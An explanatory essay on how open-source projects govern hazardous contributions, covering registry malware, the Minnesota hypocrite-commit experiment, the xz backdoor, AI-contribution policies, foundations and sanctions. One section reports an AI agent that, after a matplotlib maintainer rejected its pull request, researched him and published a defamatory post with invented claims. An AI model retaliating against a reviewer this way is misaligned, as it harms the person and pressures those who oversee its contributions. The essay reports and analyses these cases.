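# How open-source communities govern hazardous and dual-use contributions, and what could govern open AI models and agents

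## What is a hazardous contribution, and who in open source can act on one?

Open-source software is software that anyone may read, use, change and pass on. The usual test is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), a list of ten conditions on how people may distribute a program. They require source code in the form a programmer would edit, and a licence that allows modified versions and doesn't exclude any group of people or field of use.

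A hazardous contribution is code, data, a model or information that someone offers to an open community and that could cause serious harm if people accept, host or use it. Open-source communities regularly receive contributions that could do damage, because anyone may offer a change to their software or publish a program of their own. Many hazardous contributions are dual-use, which means that they serve protective or ordinary purposes as well as harmful ones. For example, a program that guesses weak passwords is as useful to an intruder as to an administrator who wants to find those passwords first. No single authority rules on hazardous contributions, because several parties each control part of the path from the code's author to the machine that runs it, and most of them can act only on their own part.

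### From a proposed change to an installed package

For example, a small Python library might extract dates from text. Its code is in a repository, a folder with a full record of past changes. The repository is on a code host, a site such as GitHub where developers store, discuss and develop source code. A stranger who wants the library to handle Japanese dates makes a fork, a copy of the repository under her own account. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) notes that this takes a single click on GitHub. She then edits her copy and sends the edit back as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the original.

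The decision then falls to a maintainer, who has authority to accept changes into the project and publish its releases. The maintainer can refuse, ask for a rewrite or leave the request unanswered. Even after a refusal, the stranger may keep her fork and develop it separately. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lists rejected pull requests and unresponsive maintainers among the usual reasons such independent "hard forks" begin. The maintainer controls only what is released under the library's name. The Open Source Definition allows for this by letting a licence require modified versions to carry a different name or version number.

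Some projects also have a foundation, a non-profit legal body that holds money, trademarks and infrastructure for open-source projects. The foundation can act on things that no maintainer personally owns, such as the project's name or servers. A library this small probably doesn't have one.

The code host does not normally review changes, but it can delete the repository, suspend the account or make the project harder to reach. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) describe a project that makes face-swapping software for deepfakes, videos that put one person's likeness on another. They report that GitHub put the repository behind a login wall, and that a project leader adopted a code of conduct as a condition for getting the wall removed.

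A merged change reaches users only after the maintainer, or a build system the maintainer has set up, packs the code into a release and uploads it to a package registry, a service from which developers' tools automatically install published software. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. *CHASE* (2026) reports that PyPI has nearly 640,000 packages and that anyone may upload one, so a registry receives much code that no maintainer of an established project has looked at. Registry staff can delete a package, or quarantine it so that nobody can install it while they decide whether to delete it.

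Many installers fetch packages from a mirror, a server that copies the registry at intervals, and the mirror's operator can also delete packages. The last party who can act is the user, whose installer fetches the date library and everything it depends on. She can set a cooldown, a fixed delay before the installer accepts a newly published release. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed a set of incidents on package registries and found that the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most 2.5 days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out every release whose removal time is known.

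Attackers have broken in at nearly every point along this path. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a security framework for software supply chains, matches each point with a real case. At SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, a contractor with repository access added code that redirected funds to themselves. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which users download directly. In the event-stream case, an attacker who controlled a dependency published a malicious version without a matching change in the source code. A second reviewer might have caught the SushiSwap change, but code review could not have caught the other two because the harmful code never appeared in a pull request. Someone who steals the date library's publishing credentials could likewise release malware even if the maintainer reads every line that strangers submit.

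### Four kinds of hazard

Most people think of a hazardous contribution as malicious code in disguise. A package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service sat on PyPI from March 2021 until someone discovered it in November 2024, and by then, according to *CHASE*, it had 37,100 downloads. That is far longer than the median of 3.1 hours, probably because fewer people watch an obscure package than a popular one. Many of the short-lived releases came from attackers who had taken over the account of an established publisher.

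Information about an unfixed flaw can be dangerous even if it contains no harmful code, because a skilled reader can turn it into an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner did not allow. *Did You Forkget It?* deals with a common case, in which developers publicly fix a flaw in one repository while forks of that repository stay vulnerable. The published fix protects users of the original but also shows attackers where to look in the forks. Some of the flaws left in forks are harmless. The maintainer of a Sony fork of the Linux kernel pointed out that flaws specific to x86 processors do not affect the fork, which runs on ARM processors, even where the faulty code is present.

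An openly labelled exploit or attack tool doesn't deceive the people who download it. On May 12, 2026, the source code of Shai-Hulud, a worm that had spread through npm packages, appeared on GitHub under the name of TeamPCP, the hacking group behind several of that year's attacks. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026), GitHub soon removed the code, but users had already made multiple forks.

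Another group is lawful tools and models with harmful uses, such as the deepfake software. The most contested of these are now open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run, whatever the licence. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that a few open-weight video generators, including Alibaba's Wan 2.x, had become the dominant tools for making realistic sexual videos of people without their consent, though the same models also make ordinary videos. The researchers counted sexual content in general as a proxy for the non-consensual kind.

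The same code can move from one kind to another, because what the recipient knows matters as much as what the code does. *Shai-Hulud worm copycats emerge after source code leak* (Paganini, 2026) reports that within about a week of TeamPCP's release, at least one attacker was using modified versions of the worm against npm developers. SecurityWeek described four malicious npm packages from one attacker, one of which contained the worm's code. That code had been openly labelled as a weapon on GitHub, but it was disguised when it reached npm.

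### Who gets hurt

For governance, the most useful question is whether a contribution harms the person who installs it or somebody else. A credential stealer harms its installer, but when a man runs a face-swapping program, the harm falls on the woman whose face he uses.

Widder and colleagues draw a closely related distinction, which they treat as a continuum. At one end are implementation harms, which come from problems in code, algorithms or data that developers could fix without changing what the software is for. At the other end are use-based harms, which no fix would remove because the use itself is the problem. The two distinctions don't always match. A biased face classifier has an implementation fault, but it may hurt people who never installed anything. Still, who will support removal depends on whether the person running the code is also the person it harms.

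When code harms the person who installs it, nearly everyone wants it removed, including the user, the registry, the code host and any maintainer whose project's name the attacker has borrowed. Open source also makes the culprit easier to find, since anyone can read a suspicious line and trace it to the account that added it. One person interviewed by Widder and colleagues recalled a closed-source face-swapping program in which somebody had hidden a cryptocurrency miner, and saw published source code as the protection against that. Disagreements in such cases are mostly about facts. Bae and Yagemann (2026) scanned Go modules for *Beyond Takedown*, and their tool flagged 2,297 items. Eight were legitimate installation routines, for Docker and Homebrew among others, that download and run a program in the same way as the malware did. Removing such code by mistake harms an innocent developer,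 but nobody involved argues that real credential stealers should stay up.

The situation is different when the user wants the software. Its maintainers want it to exist for the sake of other users, and the person harmed is outside the community and may never have heard of the project. There is no bug to fix, because the program works as its makers intended. Widder and colleagues argue that open source lets people see clearly how code works but not what others do with it, so accountability is strong for the code and weak for its use. A leader of the deepfake project told them that he sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports. He used the reports to fix the software and tried not to read the rest.

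That project's leaders did refuse technical support to people who wanted to make pornographic deepfakes, and they banned some who asked. They acted partly from personal conviction and partly under outside pressure, since Google had dropped the project from its search results and GitHub had put up the login wall. The evidence is thin. It comes from eleven interviews in a single project, which the researchers approached because it had taken a public stand on ethics, so other projects may well do less. The leaders complained that a rival's GitHub page linked straight to a pornographic website and apparently faced no such restrictions.

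People have had the same argument about models. In 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a model hub (a site that hosts its users' models and datasets). The company blocked access to the model, and an anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool" (Gorwa and Veale, *Moderating model marketplaces*, 2024). Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both a tool and a container of content, which makes it harder to moderate than a picture or a post.

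A community sometimes cares about harm to third parties. Shai-Hulud targeted open-source developers themselves, and few of them had any reason to defend its presence on GitHub. Security defenders still had a use for the code, and Datadog's researchers obtained a copy before it disappeared and analyzed how it worked. Interests also conflict over information about flaws, because the people it puts at risk need it to protect themselves. They have reason to argue about when it is released and who hears first, but much less reason to want it suppressed permanently.

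### What removal leaves behind

Removing something from one place seldom destroys the copies elsewhere. According to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, when the owner of a public repository deletes it, its public forks survive. The oldest active fork becomes the new upstream, the repository to which the others send their pull requests. Copies on people's own computers also survive.

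Mirrors pass on malware without anyone intending it. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) explains that a mirror copies PyPI on a schedule, including any malware there at the time. *IntelliRadar* (2024) adds that mirrors receive no formal notice when PyPI later deletes the package. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) counted more than 4,500 malicious packages on major mirrors, with over 200,000 downloads in total. Four mirrors, including Tencent's and Tsinghua University's, each held more than 1,000, while Aliyun's and Huawei's held only a few, which suggests that a careful operator can keep a mirror fairly clean.

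Go's public module proxy deliberately stores every version that passes through it so that developers can later rebuild a program with the same result, even if the original repository has gone. Bae and Yagemann studied a campaign in which attackers cloned legitimate modules and added hidden code that downloads and runs a program as soon as the module starts up inside a developer's software. The GitHub repositories for 74 of the malicious versions had vanished by June 2025, but the proxy still served all 74 in July. Of 1,586 versions whose repositories had gone by August, at least 1,577 had been available from the proxy in July. This larger count is weaker evidence that copies remain available after a repository disappears, because the researchers did not systematically check the proxy again afterwards. Cleanup involved both GitHub, which removed 684 repositories, and Google's Go team, which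 dealt with 1,377 versions on the proxy.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, there is no second organisation that can be asked to act. Release cannot be undone, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, and a developer who finds a flaw cannot make anyone install the corrected version. People who want the flaw have good reason to keep the old version. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) adds that users can alter the parts of an open AI system independently and remove its safeguards, which makes its later uses harder to predict than those of ordinary software.

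How much the surviving copies matter depends on whether people look for them. Victims of a credential stealer install it by accident, through a mistyped name or an automatic update, so deleting it from the registry protects almost everyone who installs from there. The copies that remain dangerous are those on mirrors and proxies that tools fetch automatically. But users who want the removed content will search for it. After Civitai, a hub for image and video models, banned models of real people in May 2025, users organised to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face.

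Many people in the deepfake project concluded from this that restrictions were pointless, and some thought they would backfire. One leader expected that if he built in filters, someone would fork the code without them and users would drift to a community with no ethical rules. Kamachee and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They mainly compare the situation to digital piracy, citing a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find the pirated material. They add that many people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill, and that a modest obstacle may stop them. A participant in the deepfake project similarly said that restrictions would not stop very good programmers but would put off many people who only want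 the end result.

The piracy comparison probably makes removal look slightly more effective than it is. Someone who pirates films has to search again for each one, whereas someone who has found a model can keep using the same file indefinitely. The argument that removal deters people by adding effort still holds for casual users, but it is weakest for skilled ones. Attackers adapted the Shai-Hulud code within days, even though the repository was on GitHub only briefly.

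## How do projects keep harmful code from being merged?

Harmful code is easiest to stop before a maintainer merges it, because copies survive almost any removal. Projects rely mainly on code review, in which someone other than the author reads a proposed change and decides whether to accept it. Review catches many mistakes, but it is weaker against a contributor who sets out to deceive, and it gives no protection against a maintainer who can publish without anyone's approval.

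### What reviewers check and what they take on trust

In most projects anyone may propose a change, but only a maintainer may approve it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, a contributor emails a patch (a text listing the lines to add and remove) to a public mailing list and to the maintainer of the part it affects. Under the kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines*, the description of a patch that comes out of research should explain the problem, how it could arise on a running system, how the author found it and how they tested the fix. The author also signs the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a legal statement about the work. Other developers raise objections, the author revises the patch, and the maintainer merges or drops it.

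A reviewer can see the changed lines, the author's explanation and any automated test results, but not the author's motive. She often can't tell who the author is either, because Git, the program most projects use to record changes, accepts any name and email address the user enters. She may also miss how a few new lines interact with code in another file. A commenter on Edge's *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (2021), an article in the Linux news outlet LWN, pointed out that to confirm a reported bug is real, a reviewer has to repeat the analysis the author should have done. He argued that if everyone in the chain did that, Linux would have barely got past its early versions.

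In *An update on the UMN affair*, LWN editor Corbet (2021) wrote that maintainers are overworked and cannot properly review every patch, so they have to rely on the trustworthiness of the people who send them. A newcomer usually starts with small fixes, learns from the corrections and gets lighter scrutiny after enough good patches. A few contributors eventually gain the right to merge changes and publish releases. Relying on reputation saves a great deal of labour, but it also lets an attacker get around review by earning a reputation or faking one.

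### The Minnesota experiment

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, tried to show that a stranger could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel through patches that looked like minor fixes. They called these patches "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a change recorded in a repository). Their *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020) describes the design. They studied 138 earlier patches that had introduced bugs, then searched the kernel for "immature vulnerabilities", places where only one condition was missing for a security flaw to exist. For example, the kernel might release memory that no later code uses, which is harmless until someone adds code that uses it. They matched three such places with small, real bugs, and for each bug wrote a fix of fewer than five lines that also supplied the missing condition. They planned to email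 each fix, wait for a maintainer to reply that it looked good, then immediately reveal the flaw and offer a correct version.

A group of kernel developers who advise the Linux Foundation gave a different account in their *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021). They traced five patches to two false identities, one of them "James Bond". One patch was an ordinary fix that a researcher had sent from the wrong account. Another was supposed to contain a flaw, but the researchers had misunderstood how the kernel handles drivers, so the patch was correct and a maintainer merged it. The other three contained real bugs, and none were merged. They received their first replies after about seven hours, four and a half hours and six days.

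Mason and colleagues concluded that review had worked as intended. That is generous, because Corbet reported that the planted bugs were not always why maintainers rejected the three patches. A reviewer who rejects a patch for another reason might have missed the bug if the rest of the patch had been sound. Three patches are also too few to estimate how often such deception succeeds. The experiment did get around the kernel's rule against anonymous contributions, because a maintainer merged a patch from a person who didn't exist.

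The affair became a crisis only in April 2021, when Aditya Pakki, another Minnesota researcher, sent the kernel developers some poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, assumed they were part of the same experiment. He told maintainers to reject anything from a umn.edu address by default, and he prepared to undo 190 of the university's earlier commits, with 68 more to check by hand. Pakki replied that the patches came from a new program he had written to find bugs. The Linux Foundation's advisers soon accepted that he had acted in good faith. The ban could not have stopped a repeat of the original experiment, because the deliberately flawed patches had come from Gmail accounts. But it put pressure on the university, which suspended the research within a day or so.

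The kernel developers then re-reviewed 435 commits, including some from other addresses that the research group had used. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 developers whom the report thanked for this work. The reviewers judged 349 commits correct and marked 39 for removal or repair. Another 25 had been wrong, but other developers had already fixed them. Roughly one commit in seven had therefore been faulty when a maintainer merged it. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota maintains that its researchers sent all their patches in good faith apart from the four in the experiment. The good-faith patches are thus much better evidence about the limits of review than those four.

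The other lesson was about consent. Wu and Lu at first argued that they had studied a process and not people. They had not asked the university's ethics board for approval beforehand, and the board later exempted the study as not being human research. A group of security researchers disagreed because the experiment's subjects were open-source developers, and said so in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter to the conference that had accepted the paper. One reviewer had spent time teaching a supposed beginner how to fix a patch that its author already knew was bad. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, conceding that they should have obtained the community's permission.

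Under the kernel's current rule, developers have consented to receive good-faith contributions but not deliberately flawed ones, and any experiment on them needs the explicit agreement of each person involved. This makes a realistic test difficult, because a reviewer who expects a trick will read more carefully than usual. Companies that send fake phishing emails to their staff avoid this problem by having a senior manager approve the test without telling staff when it will come. Wu and Lu suggested something similar in their withdrawal letter, with community leaders approving the work in advance, but the kernel's rule is stricter. It protects volunteers but leaves the kernel with little direct evidence of how well its reviewers detect deceit.

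### How the xz attacker became a maintainer

In the most serious known attack of this kind, the attacker became a maintainer and so did not need to fool a reviewer. The target was xz, a compression program whose library, liblzma, comes with nearly every Linux distribution. Its one active maintainer, Lasse Collin, worked on it unpaid. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches to the project. During 2022 several otherwise unknown accounts complained that Collin worked too slowly and urged him to share control. Investigators widely suspect that the attacker was behind those accounts too. By early 2023 Jia Tan was merging changes and publishing releases.

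On February 24, 2024, Jia Tan released xz 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. Version 5.6.1 followed on March 9. The attacker had hidden the harmful program in files that looked like test data, and a script unpacked it when a distribution built the software. Many distributions had modified their ssh server, which administrators use to log in remotely, in a way that made it load xz's library, liblzma. On those systems, anyone who held a secret key could run commands.

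Freund (2024) discovered the xz backdoor by investigating problems on a running system, not by reviewing a change. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he explained on March 29 that he had noticed ssh logins using too much processor time on a development version of Debian, along with errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the problem to xz itself. One part of the backdoor existed only in the release tarballs, the archives of source code that maintainers pack for distributions, so reading every change in the public repository would not have revealed the whole attack.

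Jia Tan, the xz attacker, got through the process by which a project chooses its maintainers, and the ordinary signs of legitimacy then made the attacker's work look trustworthy. In a reply to Freund, Liguori (2024) warned that the attacker clearly had the key used to sign releases and could have altered older archives too. Delalande (2024) hoped kernel developers would give extra scrutiny to recent patches involving the same person, since a reputation earned in one project carries over to others. Requiring two maintainers to approve every change would have made the attack harder, but xz had no second maintainer with time to spare, and that shortage of help had given Jia Tan the opening.

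### Maintainers who sabotage their own packages

Some maintainers have sabotaged their own packages. In January 2022 the maintainer of two popular JavaScript packages, colors and faker, released a version of colors that made programs that used it print gibberish in an endless loop, and he removed the code from faker. He had earlier complained that large companies used his work without paying. In March 2022 the maintainer of node-ipc, a package that lets programs exchange data, protested the invasion of Ukraine by publishing versions that overwrote files on computers whose internet addresses appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. The package reached many developers who had never chosen it, because a widely used tool for building web applications depended on it.

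Neither man needed anybody's approval to publish, because their packages, like many small ones, didn't require a second person to accept a change. A longer period of vetting wouldn't have helped, since both men had maintained their packages honestly for years. Users who had fixed the exact version of each dependency were safe until they updated. Others could go back to an older release, and volunteers soon continued faker as a fork, but only after the damage had been done.

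### Do many eyes catch malice?

The programmer Eric Raymond wrote in the 1990s that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. Defenders of open source often apply this to malicious code too, arguing that an attacker would be foolish to hide something where anyone can look. The xz case gives them some support. Freund, an outsider to the project, could trace a slow login to the backdoor because the code was public, and he did so before the backdoor reached the stable versions of the major distributions.

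But the backdoored releases had been public for almost five weeks, and Freund found them only because the attacker's sloppy code ran slowly and caused memory errors. A better-built backdoor might have lasted much longer. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to put backdoors into widely used projects. Nobody can count the attempts that went unnoticed. Raymond's claim applies only when people actually look at the code, and very few people do that for most packages.

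Review is also designed for mistakes. Someone who has made an honest mistake will usually explain the change truthfully and welcome a correction, but someone who wants to deceive can choose the part of the program that reviewers understand least and write a plausible explanation. Corbet argued that it hardly matters whether bugs are deliberate, because a careless process will let in both kinds. A reader, PengZheng (2021), objected that a deliberate flaw can be much harder to find. Better testing is worthwhile whatever the author's motive, because an intruder can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one. But figures on how many honest mistakes review catches will overstate how well it catches planted flaws.

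Some defences depend less on judging the author. Projects can build releases automatically from the public repository so that nothing extra gets into them, and they can run fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it fails. Wu and Lu recommended more such automated testing. A malicious maintainer can weaken these defences too. In 2023 Jia Tan persuaded OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source projects, to disable a feature in its xz builds that the backdoor later used.

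### Contributions made with AI

Review depends on attention and reputation, and AI-written code strains both because it takes little effort to produce. A member of the technical committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, proposed a 19,000-line change generated with Claude Code, and more than 80 developers backed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. To study how projects are responding, Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, searched the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub for explicit rules on AI contributions and found 37 projects that had them. Links from those rules to other policies brought the total to 67 (58 repositories and nine wider communities). Two researchers independently coded the February 2026 versions of the texts for the concerns behind them and the measures they contained.

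The researchers sorted the projects into three groups by their main approach to AI-assisted work. Forty projects accept it under special conditions, fourteen mainly exclude it, and thirteen apply the same quality rules whatever tool the contributor used. The groups overlap, because 23 projects mix approaches. The figures don't show how common such rules are in open source generally, because the researchers looked for projects that had them and started with the most popular ones.

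QEMU, which emulates computer hardware in software, refuses any contribution that its maintainers believe contains AI-generated code. NetBSD, an operating system, presumes such code to be "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team before anyone commits it. Both projects worry mainly about copyright. A ban spares maintainers from arguing about each case, but they cannot reliably recognise AI-written code, so the ban depends largely on contributors' honesty.

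Other projects ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, allows AI only in an assisting role and requires disclosure of all use. Spec Kit, a toolkit for AI-assisted programming, also requires disclosure, so that reviewers can decide how much scrutiny a change needs. Yang and colleagues note that little is known about how many contributors comply. JabRef, a reference manager, has a file in its repository that instructs AI agents not to write entire pull requests or submit changes automatically. This can prevent unwanted submissions before they reach a maintainer, but only if the agent's software reads and follows the file.

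The maintainers of tldraw, a drawing library, stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders until GitHub offers better tools for managing them. Zig, a programming language with a strict ban on AI contributions, moved from GitHub to another code host, Codeberg. Its maintainers expected fewer violations there because GitHub had been heavily promoting its own AI tools. Milder measures also reduce maintainers' workload. Jaeger, which traces requests through large software systems, limits how many pull requests a newcomer may have open at once, and PyTorch, a machine-learning library, requires each pull request to address an issue the project has already discussed. Some projects have separate rules for AI-written vulnerability reports, which take up the time of the few people who handle security.

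Few of these measures are aimed at malicious contributors. A contributor who would lie about what a patch does would also lie about who or what wrote it. Limiting the demands on reviewers' time probably improves security more than the disclosure rules do, because a maintainer with fewer patches to read can examine each one more closely. Closing a project to outsiders blocks strangers with bad intentions, but it also cuts off the supply of future maintainers, which is a serious problem for a project with as few maintainers as xz had. Vouch, a newer system that Yang and colleagues describe, lets a project require newcomers to have someone vouch for them before they take part. It would keep out large numbers of anonymous agents, but Jia Tan could easily have found someone to vouch for him after a year of useful patches.

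### An agent that retaliated

In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, after he rejected its contribution. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project had already responded to a surge of poor AI-generated code by requiring a human who can show that they understand each change. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. It addressed an issue labelled "Good first issue", a label that projects use for easy tasks that newcomers can learn from (Willison 2026).

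The agent then researched Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information and published a blog post, with some invented details, accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". It later posted an apology and kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh thought that most likely no human had ordered the attack. The agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open source by itself. He said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication. His account fits Shambaugh's guess, but an operator who wanted to avoid blame would also say this.

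The attack failed in that matplotlib kept its rule and did not merge the code. Shambaugh called it ineffectual but believed it would work today against the right person. The xz case supports his view, because public complaints helped push a tired maintainer into sharing control. Those complaints came from a handful of accounts, and the attacker still had to do more than a year of useful work to earn a maintainer's rights. Agents could make it much easier to apply such pressure and do the useful work, and one person could run many of them at once as patient contributors.

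AI agents also weaken the reputational penalty for misconduct. When kernel developers lost trust in the Minnesota researchers, they could complain to a university that cared about its reputation. The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous, and the agent had switched between models from several companies. Shambaugh said this meant no single company could see everything it was doing. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* reports that the operator eventually shut the agent down and deleted the machine it ran on. Matplotlib restores some accountability by requiring a human who understands the change, but a maintainer who questions that person online can't be sure the answers don't come from an agent.

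## What can foundations do that a single project cannot?

The xz project had no organisation behind it that could hire a second maintainer. A foundation is a legal person, so it can hire people, own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Without a foundation or company, a project's domain name and bank account usually belong to one of the volunteers. Foundations seldom use their powers to decide what goes into a program. At the Apache Software Foundation, which houses hundreds of projects, each project's committee decides what to merge, and the foundation looks after the name, servers and money.

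### Names, servers and accounts

A trademark lets its owner control who may use a project's name. In 2006 Mozilla objected when Debian, a Linux distribution, shipped a modified version of the Firefox browser under the Firefox name. Debian renamed its version Iceweasel and distributed nearly the same code for another ten years. A foundation could object in the same way if someone added spyware to its program and passed the result off as the original, but it could not stop that person from publishing under a new name. Trademark claims also take time and lawyers, and an anonymous attacker can ignore them.

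A foundation that controls the servers can act faster. The Python Software Foundation runs PyPI, so its staff and volunteers can shut out an account or delete a file. According to PyPI's review of the year (2025), they resolved 2,221 account-recovery requests in 2025 and handled more than 500 requests about who may hold a package name. They also blocked registrations from email domains that spammers were using and processed more than 2,000 malware reports. Account recovery matters for security because whoever controls an account can publish to everyone who installs its packages, and an attacker could gain that control without stealing a password by persuading the support team to hand over the account.

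Some foundations also assign CVE numbers, the identifiers that security teams use to track known flaws. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts programming tools and other open-source projects, is a CVE Numbering Authority, so it can issue these numbers for its own projects. Its staff can check a report before companies that use the software are alerted. A single project can also become a numbering authority, as the download tool curl did in 2024, but few small projects have anyone with time for the work.

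### Who pays for security work

No single Python project would hire someone to make PyPI's upload system safer, though every project on the registry benefits from that work. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project financed by large technology companies, has paid for security posts at the Python Software Foundation. Seth Larson took one of these posts in 2023 as the foundation's first security developer-in-residence. PyPI's review credits Larson and two colleagues with several improvements, including a defence against malicious ZIP files.

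The Apache Software Foundation has a central security team that receives private reports of flaws, passes each one to the affected project's committee and follows its progress. Someone who finds a flaw in an obscure Apache project therefore doesn't need to work out which of its volunteers is still active. But the project's own developers have to write the fix. When a severe flaw in Apache's logging library Log4j put servers around the world at risk in December 2021, a handful of volunteers did most of the work on the fix under great pressure.

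In 2026 the Linux Foundation also helped to get AI security tools to maintainers. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026), by the foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, explains that it joined ten companies in the project, which uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws. Maintainers were to get the tools free. A company can negotiate with one foundation far more easily than with thousands of volunteers, and a foundation is also better placed to know who really maintains a project. That knowledge matters because an attacker could use the same model to find flaws.

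Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the whole effort. It also gave $2.5 million in cash to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to Apache. The credits buy computing time, but only the much smaller cash gifts can pay people to check the model's findings.

Foundations depend on such gifts, and donors can attach conditions. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, whose annual budget was about $5 million, withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant. The money would have paid for tools to automatically screen new PyPI packages for malware. The foundation objected to terms that would have restricted its diversity programmes, including those the grant would not have funded.

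### Sanctions and the Russian kernel maintainers

A foundation also has lawyers, who may advise a project to exclude people for reasons unrelated to their code. On October 18, 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman removed about a dozen people from MAINTAINERS, the file that lists who is responsible for each part of the Linux kernel. He cited only "various compliance requirements" and said the people removed could return with enough documentation. All the names appeared to be Russian, and developers on the mailing list asked for a fuller explanation, as Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024) recounts.

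Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the removals five days later in a reply quoted in the title of The Insider's *I’m Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?* Another kernel maintainer, James Bottomley, then published the legal advice, which It's FOSS reproduced. Under this advice, people could not be in the MAINTAINERS file if their employer was on the US Treasury's main sanctions list, under a US sanctions programme, or owned or controlled by a listed company.

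The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) gives the reasoning in more detail. US sanctions impose strict liability, so a developer can break them without knowing it, and the penalties include large fines and criminal charges. The rules also cover companies that are at least half owned by sanctioned parties. Published source code generally seems to be exempt as "informational material". A kernel developer may therefore take an unsolicited patch from an employee of a sanctioned company, improve it and merge it. But if the developer discusses the patch with its author, the government might treat the advice as a service to the company. The foundation also warns against accepting a driver that makes a sanctioned company's processor work with the project.

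This advice fits badly with code review, because a reviewer who follows it has to judge a patch without asking the author how they tested it. It also explains why the affected people could no longer be maintainers, since a maintainer's job consists largely of such conversations.

The critics had good reason to object to how the removals happened. Kroah-Hartman removed the names first and asked for documents afterwards, and the developers had to wait days for the legal reasoning. Torvalds's reply made a legal precaution look like a political judgement. Some of the evidence about employers was also weak. The Insider lists one removed maintainer with an email address at a subsidiary of the state-owned bank Sberbank, but another with an address at mail.ru, a public email service that anyone can use, so the address is not evidence of an employer.

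The legal risk was real, though its extent was uncertain. The Linux Foundation concedes that the US Treasury has never clearly explained how sanctions apply to open source. A project without a foundation would have faced the same problem, because the rules also bind individual American developers, but it would have had to find its own lawyer. None of this involved hazardous code, and the people removed could still copy and change the kernel.

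### The steward in the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, gives foundations a legal role of their own. It sets security rules for software and connected devices on the EU market, and most of its duties apply to manufacturers, who market products under their own name or trademark. The foundations' role is that of "open-source software steward", defined as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained and systematic support to the development of particular open-source software intended for commercial use and ensures the software's viability.

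An individual cannot be a steward, according to *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* by OSADL, an association of industrial Linux users. A project like xz would probably have no steward. OSADL considers the Eclipse Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V., the body behind the KDE desktop, very probably to be stewards. A company can be one too. In an example from the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026), a company that publishes a free JavaScript library and uses it in a product it sells is both the library's steward and the product's manufacturer.

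Article 24, as reproduced by the compliance service Prighter, requires a steward to write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws. The steward must also cooperate with the national authorities that enforce the act and show them the policy if they give reasons for asking. Its reporting duties depend on the help it gives. Under the draft guidance, a steward that only manages a project's brand, events or donations does not have to report anything. One that provides servers or signing keys must report severe incidents that affect them, such as a break-in to a machine that builds releases. If it also supplies engineers, it must report flaws in the software once it learns that attackers are exploiting them.

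A foundation therefore takes on more legal duties as it does more useful work. The Commission published its final guidance on July 27, 2026, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026).

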